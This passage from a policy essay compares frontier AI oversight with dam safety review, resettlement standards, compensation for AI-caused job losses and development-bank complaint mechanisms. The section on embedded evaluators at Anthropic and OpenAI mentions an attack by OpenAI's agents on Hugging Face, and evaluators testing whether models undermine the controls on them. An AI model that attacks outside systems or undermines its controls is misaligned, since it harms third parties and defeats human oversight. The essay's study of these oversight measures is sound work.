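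A citizens' assembly allows for more detail. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear experts and deliberate before making recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens in 2016 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended change, but only a referendum could authorise it, and about two-thirds of voters did so in 2018. The nearest thing to a world assembly met in 2021, when 100 people chosen by lottery from around the globe deliberated on climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. It had no power over the governments there. An assembly on frontier AI could help a legislature by saying which dangers informed people will tolerate and on what terms, but its members couldn't waive everyone else's rights.

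### Polls and the Statement on Superintelligence

Polls are cheaper, and they are easier to run across countries, but the answers depend heavily on the question asked, as four results from 2025 show.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
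| The same poll | The same question | 5%: as fast as possible |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows | 80%: keep the rules; 9%: develop as fast as possible |
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries | Whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life | Medians: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |

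The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe with people who would never accept it, and the two groups want different laws. The institute that paid for the poll also campaigns for restrictions. Gallup's question is more useful because it includes a drawback, slower development, although it doesn't specify how much slower. Pew asked about a feeling, which nobody can turn into permission or refusal. None of the pollsters asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept for a given benefit, and most respondents would have had little basis for an answer.

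The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

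Both conditions would have to be met, so public enthusiasm alone couldn't lift the ban. The statement also puts the public's decision before development, which matters because a company may run a dangerous model internally long before selling it. However, the statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean 51% of Americans or a large majority in every country, as measured by a poll or a vote, and it doesn't specify who would decide. The demand to ask the public is clear, but the statement includes almost no procedure for doing so, and a petition has no more authority than a poll to bind people who didn't sign.

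### Public input into a model's rules

Some developers have consulted the public themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic then trained a small model on the public's version. It did better on tests of social bias than a model trained on the company's version, and about as well on language and mathematics.

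When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI went somewhat further in August 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules where respondents disagreed with them. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

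The exercises also concerned how a model should talk to people, but nobody asked the participants whether the company should release it. A person can have views on how politely a model should refuse a request and still object to its existence.

| Stand-in | What it can authorise | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| National law | A release, a ban or conditions, within the country | Risks to people abroad |
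| Referendum | A yes or no to a clear proposal | Detailed conditions, or a new decision for every model |
| Citizens' assembly | Nothing alone; it can recommend terms to a legislature | A release, unless a law gives it that power |
| Poll | Nothing; it tells lawmakers what people want | Any particular model |
| Public input run by a developer | Rules of behaviour that the developer agrees to adopt | The decision to build or release |

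Only the first two can authorise anything by themselves, and neither has authority beyond a country's borders. An agreement among many governments would come closer to covering everyone exposed to the risk, though it would be less representative of people who can't remove their governments.

### People living below a dam

A town downstream of the imaginary dam is a closer comparison to frontier AI deployment than the reservoir families are. Suppose 30,000 people live there. They lose no land, but the project exposes them to a small chance of a very large disaster. No lender asks for their consent. Instead, the rules are meant to make failure unlikely and escape possible.

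Since 2018, the World Bank has applied its current dam safety rules to the governments it lends to. The rules cover all dams at least 15 metres high, lower ones that hold back a lot of water, and others that are especially dangerous. The borrower must appoint a panel of at least three independent experts acceptable to the Bank. The panel reviews the site investigations, the design, the construction and the first filling of the reservoir, so it can object before construction begins. The borrower also needs separate plans for supervising construction, for monitoring instruments and for maintenance. For people living downstream, the emergency plan matters most. It must specify who decides that a failure is imminent, who warns whom, which streets would flood and how people would get out. The borrower must send it to the Bank and the panel for review at least a year before the reservoir starts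 to fill.

The mining industry tightened its own rules after a dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 at an iron ore mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left over from processing ore. Many of the dead were working at the site, where the canteen and offices stood in the path of the mud. The warning sirens did not sound. Four months earlier, TÜV SÜD, a German inspection firm hired by Vale, had certified the dam as stable. Brazilian prosecutors later alleged that the inspectors had known of the dam's problems and feared losing Vale's business.

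In August 2020 the UN Environment Programme, an investor group and the International Council on Mining and Metals published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. It requires each mine owner to appoint an "Accountable Executive", who answers directly to the chief executive for the safety of the tailings dams. This executive can delegate tasks but not accountability. An independent board must review the dams whose failure would do the most damage. The owner must involve people at risk in decisions that affect public safety, plan for emergencies with them, and publish the main safety findings.

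The standard is voluntary, though members of the mining council promised to meet it at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025. Mine owners still select and pay their reviewers, as Vale did. Big collapses are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence that the standard works. Neither set of rules gives the town a veto. The rules are best understood as setting out what people are owed when nobody can obtain consent from all of them.

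### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers promised to let outside experts work inside their companies, the closest frontier AI has come to the independent expert panels that review dams. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promises followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

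The case for giving assessors early access to a model resembles the case for reviewing a dam before construction begins. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, a dangerous model may have been in use inside the company for months. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier than the final version, and that tests of that version couldn't have caught it.

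Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

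OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ from one to the next:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
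- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

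In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He also thinks the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, confirms that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for more access. NPR reports that Apollo Research can hold substantive conversations only with pre-approved staff unless it brings OpenAI in, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

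The limits on publication matter more to the public. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above management will see it, but that committee is still part of OpenAI.

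### Independence and redaction in practice

METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, gives an early idea of what redaction does. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason if speed is itself the danger, but a company protecting a commercial lead would also give it, and a reader can't tell which motive weighed more.

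METR was nonetheless able to disagree with Anthropic in public, whereas TÜV SÜD's certificate at Brumadinho contained no dissent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

One difference is that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and computing credit. Transluce is also working at OpenAI unpaid. Evaluators can still depend on companies in other ways. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that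 it is not, because it has too few people for the job and, above all, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The lack of secure authority is the most serious problem, and it undercuts the comparison with bank examiners, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners, nor can a borrower simply dismiss its dam panel while it still needs the World Bank's money.

Dam engineers also know what to check, because they have long experience of how walls crack and leak and can test whether a design meets a stated margin of safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI nascent and doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove false. Better access won't fix that, though it may help researchers develop the missing methods.

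### What the people exposed still lack

Set against the protections for the town below the dam, the arrangements of autumn 2026 cover mainly the first row of this table.

| Protection | Below a dam | Exposed to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | A panel from the design stage, or a review board for the most dangerous tailings dams | Assessors at two developers, on terms the developers set |
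| Somebody who can withhold approval | The lender, while it still has money to pay out | Not the assessors, who can only report |
| A named executive | Required by the tailings standard | No equivalent duty in the assessors' terms |
| Warning and escape | An emergency plan with flood maps | Not part of the assessments |
| A say for those at risk | Required by the tailings standard, without a veto | None |

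The lack of a named executive would be the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, already created a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to oversee how the company carried it out. Under a stricter version, each developer would publicly name one person answerable for the harm a model could do to outsiders.

Warning people is harder with software than with floods because nobody can map in advance who will be affected. A developer could still work out which hospitals, banks and utilities an escaped or misused model would be most likely to harm, agree with them beforehand on how to raise the alarm, and rehearse the procedure. The World Internet Conference recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down a system. But a developer can't shut down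 a model that people have already downloaded. Governments aren't ready to pass on warnings either. Of the 24 countries that the report examined, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and the report found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises.

To give the public a say, a developer or a government could present the assessors' findings to a citizens' assembly drawn from several countries while there was still time to change the release. Like METR's readers in November, its members could learn what the experts had concluded about the danger, but not see most of the evidence that had persuaded them.

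## Resettlement, lost livelihoods and job loss

The town below the dam faces a small chance of disaster, but the 400 families in the valley are certain to lose their land. PS5, the IFC's standard on land acquisition and resettlement, sets out what a company owes people in their position. Its main aim is that they end up earning at least as much as before. Workers whose employers replace them with AI also lose their income, so the same aim might apply to them, although nobody has taken their land.

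### How displacement makes people poor

The most influential account of what displacement does to people comes from Michael Cernea, a sociologist who was a senior adviser at the World Bank. In *Eight Main Risks* (1996), he compared field studies from many countries and identified eight processes that together make displaced people poor. The table gives a recorded example of each.

| Risk | Example |
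|---|---|
| Landlessness | At Kiambere, Kenya, the average farm shrank from 13 hectares to 6, and family income fell by 82% |
| Joblessness | Near the Yacyretá dam, between Argentina and Paraguay, 17% of resettled people were unemployed, far more than in the general population |
| Homelessness | At Foum-Gleita, Mauritania, only 200 of 881 families managed to rebuild their homes |
| Marginalisation, meaning a slide down the economic and social scale | At Kulekhani, Nepal, most of the displaced were worse off, partly because their new land was less productive |
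| Illness and death | Around the Akosombo dam, Ghana, the rate of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, rose from 1.8% to 75% among lakeside adults |
| Food insecurity | At the Victoria dam, Sri Lanka, about 55% of resettled families still needed food stamps long afterwards |
| Loss of common property | At Rengali, India, every family had shared grazing land before the move, but only 24% had it afterwards |
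| Social breakdown | At one Indian dam, families put off marriages they could no longer afford, and community leaders disappeared from the settlements |

Money for a house and a field covers only part of what a resettled family loses. A family that gathered firewood on common land now has to buy it, and the neighbours who would have lent them a plough may live 50 kilometres away.

Cernea wanted planners to check for the eight risks before moving anyone and to plan a remedy for each, such as new farmland for people who would lose theirs, so that the predicted harms would not happen. He was arguing against the common practice of approving a project whenever its total gains exceed its total losses. A dam that brings a city $100 million and costs the families it displaces $8 million passes that test even if nobody compensates them.

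Many of the figures compare the same people before and after a move, without a comparison group. At Kiambere, for example, maize yields per hectare fell by 68%, which could reflect poor soil, poor weather or both. Results also vary a good deal. Cernea reports that at the Cirata dam in Indonesia, 59% of poor households had higher incomes after moving, while about 21% had incomes 25% below their earlier level. The eight risks are therefore a good checklist, but they don't show how many people a given project will make poor.

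### What PS5 requires

PS5 applies when a project takes people's land, or restricts how they use land and natural resources, and they have no right to refuse. They may lose their homes (physical displacement) or their assets and income (economic displacement). A negotiated sale also counts as involuntary if the buyer could have resorted to expropriation if the owner had refused to sell.

As with any other harm, the company must first look for feasible ways to avoid displacement, and it may weigh their cost. In the valley, a lower dam might save 90 of the farms but produce less electricity. The IFC also requires the company to pay particular attention to how each option would affect the poor.

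If the company can't avoid displacement, it carries out a census of who lives in the valley, what they own and how they make a living. This gives everyone a baseline for judging later whether incomes have recovered. The company also sorts people into those with legal title to the land, those with a customary or other claim that national law recognises or could recognise, and those with no claim.

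The company then sets a cut-off date, unless the government has its own procedure, and announces it throughout the area. Anyone who moves in after that date gets nothing. The cut-off discourages people from putting up huts to collect compensation, but it can hurt the families if the project stalls, because few people will repair a roof or plant fruit trees on land they expect to be flooded.

Compensation has to equal full replacement cost, which is the market value of an asset plus transaction costs, with no deduction for age. If a family's old barn would sell for $300 but an equivalent new one costs $1,500, the family should get $1,500 plus any fees. The company pays people with no claim to the land for their crops and buildings, but not for the land. Shopkeepers get the cost of reopening elsewhere and the net income they lose in the meantime. Except in cases such as disputed ownership,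 the company can't take the land until it has made the money available.

PS5 acknowledges that cash alone is often not enough, so the company must also write a plan for restoring people's livelihoods. It should offer farmers land at least as productive and well located as what they lost, and it should let people who fish keep their access to the water or give them access to something comparable. If neither is possible, the company can offer credit, training, cash or jobs. It must also support people for as long as their recovery can reasonably be expected to take. Farmers with no claim to their land are also entitled to this help.

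Finally, outside experts may carry out a completion audit, which compares the results with the plan's objectives. Whether PS5 requires one depends on the scale and complexity of the displacement. The plan counts as complete once people have received what it promised and have had "adequate opportunity" to re-establish their livelihoods. The company doesn't have to show that their incomes have recovered.

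### What PS5 leaves out

PS5 doesn't cover voluntary land sales, in which the owner can refuse and the buyer can't resort to expropriation. The reasoning is that an owner who can refuse can hold out for a fair price. *Reforming IFC Performance Standard 5 on Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2026), which more than 30 civil society groups submitted to the IFC in January, argues that people living on land that private companies want are often vulnerable to land grabs and forced evictions. Inclusive Development International, which led the drafting, wants PS5 to cover these sales and require fair negotiations.

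The submission lists several other gaps:

- A company can clear the land before it approaches the IFC. The World Bank's equivalent standard for governments covers land they took in anticipation of a project, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development requires an audit of past displacement.
- If a mine's pollution makes a village unliveable without taking any of its land, PS5 says only that the company "should consider" applying the standard.
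- If a financed slaughterhouse buys from ranchers who drive people off their land to raise more cattle, those people fall outside PS5.
- A street trader may get a better house on the edge of the city but lose every customer.

The groups also want restoration plans to stay open until people are better off than they were before the project. That would turn a duty to provide opportunities into a duty to produce results. A company could reasonably object that it doesn't control the weather or the price of maize. An auditor could answer much of this objection by comparing the displaced families with neighbours who stayed, since a drought would affect both.

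The IFC's guidance already covers part of what the groups want. The groups acknowledge that, in its guidance note on PS5, the IFC tells auditors to assess outcomes. The IFC's resettlement handbook also describes outside monitoring as critical for finding out whether livelihoods have improved or recovered. But guidance is weaker than a requirement, and a company under pressure to finish will probably follow only the text of the standard.

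### How often incomes recover

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from the World Bank's loans to governments, which fall under a resettlement policy similar to PS5. *Early Experience with Involuntary Resettlement*, a review by the Bank's evaluators, calls restored income the "overarching indicator" for judging performance, but the Bank has had great difficulty measuring it.

In April 2015 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an estimate that World Bank projects had displaced 3,350,449 people, physically or economically, between 2004 and 2013. ICIJ's *From Thousands of World Bank Documents, a Unique New Database* explains the method. Over 11 months, reporters and researchers went through the Bank's documents and took most of their numbers from resettlement plans. For finished projects without a plan, they used completion reports, but most of those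 reports contained no count of displaced people.

The total of 3.4 million displaced people is less exact than it looks, because most of it comes from borrowers' estimates made in advance. ICIJ's *124 Countries, 969 Projects, 3.4m Displaced* reports that the journalists had confirmed displacement in only 422 of the 969 projects they included. The total treats a family that lost its house the same as one that lost less than 1% of its land. It also doesn't measure how many people were left poorer, and ICIJ doesn't claim that everyone counted went without fair compensation.

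The Bank had no better figure of its own. Only 204 of its 747 active projects had a recorded number of people affected, about three million in all, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). Internal reviews in 1985 and 1993 had produced totals.

On 4 March 2015 the World Bank (2015) admitted that its oversight of resettlement often had "poor or no documentation". Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said the Bank had done a bad job of supervising projects and carrying out its plans, and had failed to track whether anyone followed its policies. The announcement came five days after reporters sent the Bank detailed questions, according to ICIJ (2015). The Bank promised better supervision and a new database. In a joint letter, 85 organisations and experts objected that the Bank had no plan to find and compensate people it had already harmed.

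The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014) is the most useful of the documents it released. Bank specialists read the files of 59 projects, contacted the staff in charge where necessary, and rated the results. The satisfactory and unsatisfactory columns below include marginal ratings.

| Result | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unknown | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
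| Compensation for land and other assets | 41 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Relocation | 15 | 2 | 27 | 15 |
| Restored incomes or livelihoods | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |

The Bank defends its record by saying that results were overwhelmingly satisfactory wherever it had enough information to judge. For incomes, that was 17 out of 19 projects, but another 24 projects also needed to restore incomes and nobody knew their results. The success rate across all 43 could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if all the unknown cases went badly, to 95%, if they all went well. The unknown cases may well be worse than the known ones, since a borrower that doesn't track incomes probably isn't working hard to restore them.

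The files also became less informative as the projects went on. The plans for nine projects didn't show how many people would lose income, and the later documents for 24 projects didn't show how many had lost it. The borrowers had mostly recorded payments for assets and seldom asked whether those payments replaced the lost income.

Studies of individual dams show that recovery is possible but can be expensive. Cernea cites a survey in Indonesia which found that families who had received cash for their land a few years earlier owned 47% less land than before, and their income had halved. A World Bank presentation on dam resettlement reports that incomes nearly doubled in a Chinese case that cost $24,000 per family. Officials there had arranged jobs and timed the moves to coincide with new livelihoods. In an Indonesian case that cost $7,000 per family, incomes mostly recovered, largely through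 the families' own efforts.

China's economy was growing fast at the time, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Cernea warns that many of the new Chinese enterprises that hired displaced farmers soon failed, leaving the farmers with neither work nor land.

### Why job loss falls between the standards

PS5 counts wages as part of a livelihood, but it applies only when the loss comes from taking land or restricting its use. A farmhand who loses work because a reservoir covers somebody else's field could therefore ask for help under it, but a call-centre worker who loses a job to an AI model could not.

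PS2, the IFC's labour standard, covers mass dismissals. Before dismissing a group of workers for economic, technical or organisational reasons, a company must look for alternatives, such as shorter hours or retraining. If it finds none, it must consult the workers and write a plan to reduce the harm. It must also pay, on time, any notice and severance that the law or a collective agreement requires. PS2 sets no minimum severance of its own and doesn't require the company to restore workers' incomes.

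These rules protect only the staff whom the financed company employs directly. Suppose a call-centre company in a middle-income country licenses a model from a foreign developer and dismisses 1,000 of its employees. Their protection depends on which company the IFC has financed:

- If it has financed the developer, PS2 covers mass dismissals of the developer's programmers but not of the call-centre staff.
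- If it has financed the call-centre company, the 1,000 workers get the dismissal procedure.
- If it has financed a bank that outsources its customer service to the call centre, the 1,000 are at most "contracted workers", whom PS2 leaves out of the dismissal rules.

The first and third cases resemble the one in Cambodia, where the borrowers who lost their land were customers of a financed lender, not its neighbours. The IFC didn't write either standard with AI in mind, so applying them to the call centre is an inference from their wording.

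### What 1,000 workers lose

Suppose each worker earned $8,000 a year. They all spend a year without pay and then find jobs that pay 20% less for three years. The employer gives them three months' severance.

| | Each worker | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One year without pay | $8,000 | $8.0 million |
| Three years at 20% less | $4,800 | $4.8 million |
| Total loss | $12,800 | $12.8 million |
| Severance | $2,000 | $2.0 million |
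| Loss not covered | $10,800 | $10.8 million |

Severance replaces about 16% of the loss. An employer could follow PS2 to the letter and leave the other 84% with the workers.

PS5's steps would transfer to the call centre fairly easily. The employer would first try to avoid dismissals, perhaps by giving the model only the simplest calls and not replacing people who leave. The census would be easier than in the valley, because the payroll shows who works there and what they earn. The census would have to come before the first dismissals, or the employer could cut staff quietly and count only those who remained. After three years, an auditor could compare the workers' wages with those of similar staff at companies that hadn't bought the model.

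The restoration plan would be harder to design well. Land-for-land compensation has no obvious equivalent here, because an employer can't provide 1,000 similar jobs. It would most likely offer retraining, which in Cernea's experience provides skills but not necessarily jobs. If the employer only had to provide an adequate opportunity, a six-week course might be enough for the plan to count as complete.

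The main objection is that nobody owns a job the way a farmer owns a field. Employers have long been free to replace people with machines, and societies that let them do so have become richer. Saving jobs can also be expensive for everyone else. Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, a guide to assessing how an AI system affects jobs, cites an estimate that American tariffs on tyres in 2011 cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job they saved.

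That is a strong argument against forbidding the dismissals, but a weaker one against compensating the workers. PS5 requires livelihood restoration because the farmers couldn't refuse, and it requires the same help for those with no claim to their land. The call-centre staff couldn't refuse either. The remaining difference is that the farmers lose out to a single project that can budget for their losses, whereas job losses from AI may come from thousands of separate decisions by employers.

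### Who owes the money

Employers rarely cut jobs for one reason. Suppose the call centre also lost a big client and moved some work to a cheaper country, so that AI caused 40% of the cuts. AI's share of the loss would then be $5.12 million. Nobody can tell which 400 workers would otherwise have kept their jobs, so the fairest method is probably to pay each of the 1,000 workers 40% of their loss, or $5,120.

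Whoever sets that percentage may have a reason to misstate it. An employer that owed compensation would play down AI's role, while one that wanted to impress investors might exaggerate it. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had hurt quality and that the company was hiring people again.

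Even with an agreed figure, there are three candidates to pay the $5.12 million.

**The deployer.** The call-centre company chose to dismiss the workers, knows who they are and keeps the savings. Dismissing these 1,000 people saves it $8 million a year in wages, of which $3.2 million is AI's 40% share. The bill would take up about 19 months of those savings, not counting the cost of the model. The company might answer that competitors using the same model would have taken its clients if it had kept everyone on. That may explain the cuts, but it doesn't justify making the workers bear almost all the cost.

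The developer profits from every customer that replaces staff, but it usually can't see who has lost a job. If this customer pays it $500,000 a year, the bill would exceed ten years of that revenue. The developer is more responsible if it helped design the model to replace these particular workers, or trained it on recordings of their calls. Partnership on AI treats the use of agents' recordings to automate customer service as a warning sign in itself. A developer that trains on those recordings has taken something from the workers, much as it would by training on a people's radio archive without asking.

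The state can spread the cost across all taxpayers, many of whom gain from cheaper services. But the workers' government may be unable to tax the developer. Partnership on AI points out that companies in rich countries develop labour-saving technology that then spreads to countries badly short of formal jobs.

The deployer should pay first, because it made the decision and has the payroll records. It could owe a fixed amount well above three months' wages, which would avoid arguments about the 40%. The state is better placed to support people who are still out of work when that money runs out, and it could recover part of the cost from developers it can tax. This would divide responsibility roughly according to how much control each party has, as PS1 does when several companies cause the same harm.

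### What is known about AI and jobs

Forecasts of job loss are common and often poorly founded. Dunn, a member of Harvard Law School's Labor and Employment Lab, describes a report from Senator Bernie Sanders that projected nearly 100 million lost American jobs over a decade, an estimate ChatGPT made from job descriptions. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years.

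Studies of actual employment have found smaller effects. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, including customer support staff, to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

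Economists at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among the American workers most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. Anthropic sells the technology, so it isn't a neutral source, though its findings fit the earlier ones. Models have improved considerably since then, and the effects may have grown.

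If the damage comes mainly through reduced hiring, standards modelled on PS2 and PS5 won't cover most of it. A 22-year-old who never gets a first job hasn't been dismissed and won't appear on any payroll or in any census of affected people. Only help that doesn't depend on having lost a particular job could reach that person.

### Schemes that don't require proof of blame

New York State has tried to find out how often AI causes layoffs. Its law requires employers with at least 50 staff to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the notice form has included a box to tick if AI or other automation was a reason. Press reports that year found that no employer had ticked it. That doesn't prove AI caused no layoffs, because employers fill in the form themselves and have little to gain from ticking the box. The box also can't record what share of the cuts AI caused.

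Congress created trade adjustment assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme has provided retraining, longer unemployment benefits and help with moving. Workers didn't have to show that any company was at fault, but they did have to show that imports or offshoring had contributed to the layoff. Dunn writes that critics considered the programme too narrow, and that Congress let it expire in June 2022, leaving only workers already approved to receive benefits.

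Evaluations of the programme disagree. In 2012, researchers at the firm Mathematica found that participants were still earning less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used differences in how often government investigators approved petitions to estimate what participants gained. He found that workers who won approval earned about $50,000 more over ten years than comparable workers who didn't, though the annual advantage had faded by the end. His method better separates the programme's effect from differences between the workers, so retraining looks more promising than the dam projects suggest, at least in a rich country with plenty of other jobs.

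The programme also offered some workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. An older call-centre worker whose annual pay fell from $8,000 to $6,400 would receive $1,600 over two years. This would not compensate for the year without work, which accounts for most of the loss.

Dunn proposes automatically enrolling everyone named in a mass layoff notice, so that nobody has to establish whether AI caused the layoffs. All 1,000 call-centre workers would then get help, whether AI had caused 40% of the cuts or none. The drawback is the added cost of helping workers whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. Dunn suggests that states could charge AI companies licence fees to help fund the scheme.

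A public wealth fund goes further and pays people who haven't lost a job. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay a similar dividend, which would also reach young people who never got a first job.

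| Scheme | What triggers help | What a dismissed worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| New York's notice | A mass layoff | 90 days' warning, but no compensation |
| Trade adjustment assistance | A layoff linked to imports or offshoring | Retraining, longer benefits and, for some older workers, part of the lost wages |
| Automatic enrolment | Any mass layoff that requires a notice | Similar help, with no need to show the cause |
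| Public wealth fund | Residence | The same dividend as everyone else |

The fund is the easiest to administer and the least fair to people who lose the most. A $1,000 dividend would replace less than a tenth of the call-centre worker's loss, and a neighbour whose job was safe would receive the same amount. Automatic enrolment sends more of the money to people who need it, so a government that could afford only one of the two should probably start with enrolment.

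Neither would help the call-centre staff if they worked in Manila and the developer paid its fees and taxes in the United States. Partnership on AI mentions proposals for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing very large profits with the whole world, but says more research is needed on how to make sure they keep that promise.

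## Independent complaint mechanisms and their record

A company's promise to restore somebody's income means little if nobody can enforce it. Development banks therefore let people complain to independent accountability mechanisms such as the CAO, which report to the bank's board or president. These mechanisms have often found that a bank broke its own rules, but they have been much less successful at getting the harm repaired.

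### From the Narmada river to the Inspection Panel

The first mechanism resulted from opposition to a dam in western India. In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend $450 million for Sardar Sarovar, a dam and canal network on the Narmada river to carry water to dry parts of Gujarat. The reservoir would force at least 100,000 people to move, many of them from tribal communities. Opponents formed the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), and their allies abroad lobbied the governments that fund the Bank.

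In 1991 the World Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review of the Sardar Sarovar dam project in India. The Bank had never before let outsiders examine one of its projects in this way. Morse's team reported in June 1992 that the Bank and the Indian authorities had started without properly counting the people who would have to move, and that they couldn't resettle all of them adequately under the conditions at the time. They also hadn't properly assessed the environmental effects. The Bank had not followed its own policies on these matters. The team advised it to "step back" from the project.

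The board decided to continue if India met a set of targets within six months. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993, just before the deadline, and finished the dam without the Bank. The valley was still flooded, but the review changed the Bank by prompting American legislators, whose votes it needed to refill its fund for the poorest countries, to press for a permanent body that could do what Morse had done.

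The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes the Panel as a concession that the Bank was forced to make by harmed communities, and says that the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted it.

The Panel could examine only the Bank's loans to governments. In 1995 Chileans complained about the Pangue dam on the Biobío river, and the Panel had to turn them away because the IFC had financed the dam. The Bank's president commissioned a separate review of the project, and in 1999 the IFC and MIGA got their own complaint mechanism, the CAO.

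### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose the family with the stony replacement field gets nowhere with the dam company and turns to the CAO. Under the CAO's 2021 policy, the case would go through these steps:

1. **Complaint.** One person can file, in any language and without a lawyer, or can ask an organisation to do it. The CAO will keep names secret on request. The harm need not have happened yet.
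2. **Eligibility.** The CAO has 15 working days to check that the IFC or MIGA is involved in the project, that the complaint concerns environmental or social harm, and that the complainant may be affected. If the IFC has already left the project, the CAO can accept a complaint only in exceptional circumstances and for up to 15 months.
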